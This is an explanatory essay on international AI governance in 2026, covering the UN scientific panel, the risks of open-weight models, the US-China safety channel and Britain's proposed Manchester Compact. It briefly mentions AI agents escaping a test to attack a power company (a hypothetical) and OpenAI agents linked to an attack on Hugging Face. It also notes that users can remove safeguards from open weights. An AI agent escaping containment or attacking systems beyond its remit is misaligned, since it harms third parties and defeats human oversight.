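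The UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists on AI in 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July, and its first full report is due in 2027. The members come from every region and don't speak for their governments. The General Assembly barred the panel from studying military AI.

Both reports credit open weights with helping people who can't afford to train a model, but warn that users can remove the safeguards and that developers can't monitor copies. In the UN panel's comparison, the developer of a closed model has the "maximum" ability to limit misuse, which is still "insufficient", while the developer of an open-weight model has "almost none". The panel says closing this gap is important if the world is to keep the benefits of open weights as the models become dangerous.

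This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, which also cites the first report several times. The two are better read as one scientific assessment that more people have endorsed.

Both reports leave the main decisions to governments. Bengio and colleagues ask but don't decide whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as stricter testing, or get exemptions, such as from reporting rules. They also leave open who should be accountable when someone modifies a model and causes harm. For models too weak to be dangerous, they think the benefits of open release may outweigh the risks, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. They come closest to a rule when they write that open developers shouldn't release models without evaluating the risks, including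 the risks after someone removes the safeguards.

Shared facts won't settle the remaining disagreements. Suppose two governments accept that publishing a certain model would cause $1 billion of extra cybercrime a year in each country. One country has several closed developers and would gain only $500 million from free access to the model. The other has none and would gain $2 billion. The first government would oppose the release and the second would support it, though both had read the evidence correctly. A common report is still useful because it lets the governments see that they need to bargain over who gains and who loses. Without it, each might suspect the other of inventing the danger or hiding it.

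The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By December the gap was about three months. The UN panel can publish short briefs between its main reports, but it has not yet suggested open weights as a subject. A brief after each major open-weight release would be more useful to governments than a chapter once a year.

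Governments are supposed to discuss the panel's findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, days after the preliminary report came out, and will meet next in New York in 2027. The resolution that created it includes open AI models among the subjects for discussion. The Dialogue has no power to make rules, but it is open to every UN member, unlike the G7 and the G20.

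### Countries that depend on access

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and many have had little say in the rules for these developers. According to a count cited by the United Nations panel, 118 countries, about three in five UN members, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Most are in the global South.

Governments in this position have tended to ask for access and help more than for limits. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report that "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing and data were essential for India and the global South. He didn't define "responsible", and governments would have to negotiate what it means.

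Open weights give countries in the global South more control over their data and their access to AI. But the United Nations panel warns that these countries are especially vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer resources to prevent it or recover from it. Safeguards can also fail more often in languages with little training data. A developer that tested a model mainly in English might not notice that the model will help with a scam on an East African mobile payment service.

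These countries could therefore gain from a limit on the most dangerous models, but they have little reason to accept one without something in return. The panel suggests that coalitions of countries pool their money, data and computing power, and that regions set up their own AI safety institutes. These institutes would let a government judge for itself whether a model is too dangerous to publish, whereas now it would mostly have to trust tests from a country whose companies compete with that model.

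### The American and Chinese talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

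The September meeting still produced an agreement on a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the American government also announced a regular dialogue on AI. The channel is meant for incidents. For example, if an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could stop them from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons.

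A government can send such a message only if it knows what happened. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and the American government couldn't have warned anyone before then. If an attack came from a modified copy of an open-weight model, the two governments might not know who was running it. The channel will therefore work best for accidents at large developers of closed models, if they report quickly to their own governments.

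The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced chips to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

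The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

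Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a text, the two sides can't tell whether "involved" means that an officer approves each strike or that a general approved the system a year earlier. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one Xi and Joe Biden reached in 2024, but it commits the two governments to less. The 2024 agreement said only that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

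None of the public accounts of the three meetings includes a position on open weights. This is understandable, since publishing weights is central to how several Chinese companies compete abroad. The two governments with the most power over frontier models have therefore not publicly begun to negotiate about releasing model weights.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that he wants the G20 to adopt when Britain leads the group in 2027. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, so it includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact:

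- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's main worry is that AI will soon improve itself without human direction. None of the four guardrails is about open weights, but open weights would make three of them harder to apply. Nobody can stop every copy of a published model, and its developer can report only the incidents it hears about. The last guardrail is the most difficult. A strict reading would rule out publishing any model that could do serious harm, while a loose one would require only that developers take reasonable precautions. Independent checking is the easiest guardrail to apply, and publishing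 the weights makes part of it even easier.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Those details should show whether Britain intends the Compact to cover open releases. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A standard can require developers to run particular tests, but passing them doesn't yet guarantee that a model is safe.

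Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also wants this agreement before it passes its own AI law. Waiting could spare companies from following a British rule and then a conflicting international one. But it leaves Britain asking other countries to accept obligations that it hasn't put on developers at home, and if the talks fail, Britain will still have no AI law.

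Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China. The need for both is hard to dispute, since they are home to almost all the leading developers and the G20 decides by consensus. Either could block the Compact or agree only to a vague version.

### Where governments agree

Governments agree most readily that humans should stay in control of AI. Xi, Burnham and Bessent all endorsed the idea within ten weeks of one another. They can agree partly because the idea is so broad. Burnham applies it to AI that builds better AI, and Bessent applies it to weapons. It is also unclear which humans they mean, since a person who uses a modified open-weight model to commit a crime is still a human in control of an AI.

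Incident reporting is a more practical point of agreement. The US-China channel and the Manchester Compact both include it, and the EU and three American states already require it. A government gives up little by reporting an accident that its rival will probably discover anyway. If the countries also agreed on what counts as an incident, a company could write one report and send it to all of them.

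Binding limits are much further away. Trump resisted curbs in September, and the accord he signed with American companies five days later was voluntary. Xi speaks more favourably of safeguards, but Beijing hasn't offered to stop publishing the weights of models above any agreed level of danger. Countries that depend on open models would also want to know what they would get in exchange for accepting limits.

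Who may inspect a model could be the hardest question to settle. The Seoul text mentions independent evaluators and a company's home government but gives neither a right of access. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, but China may not regard Britain, a close American ally, as neutral. British and American officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public, so cross-border testing is possible once a foreign developer lets outsiders use a model. Letting a rival's inspectors examine a model its developer has kept secret would be a far bigger concession, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered it.
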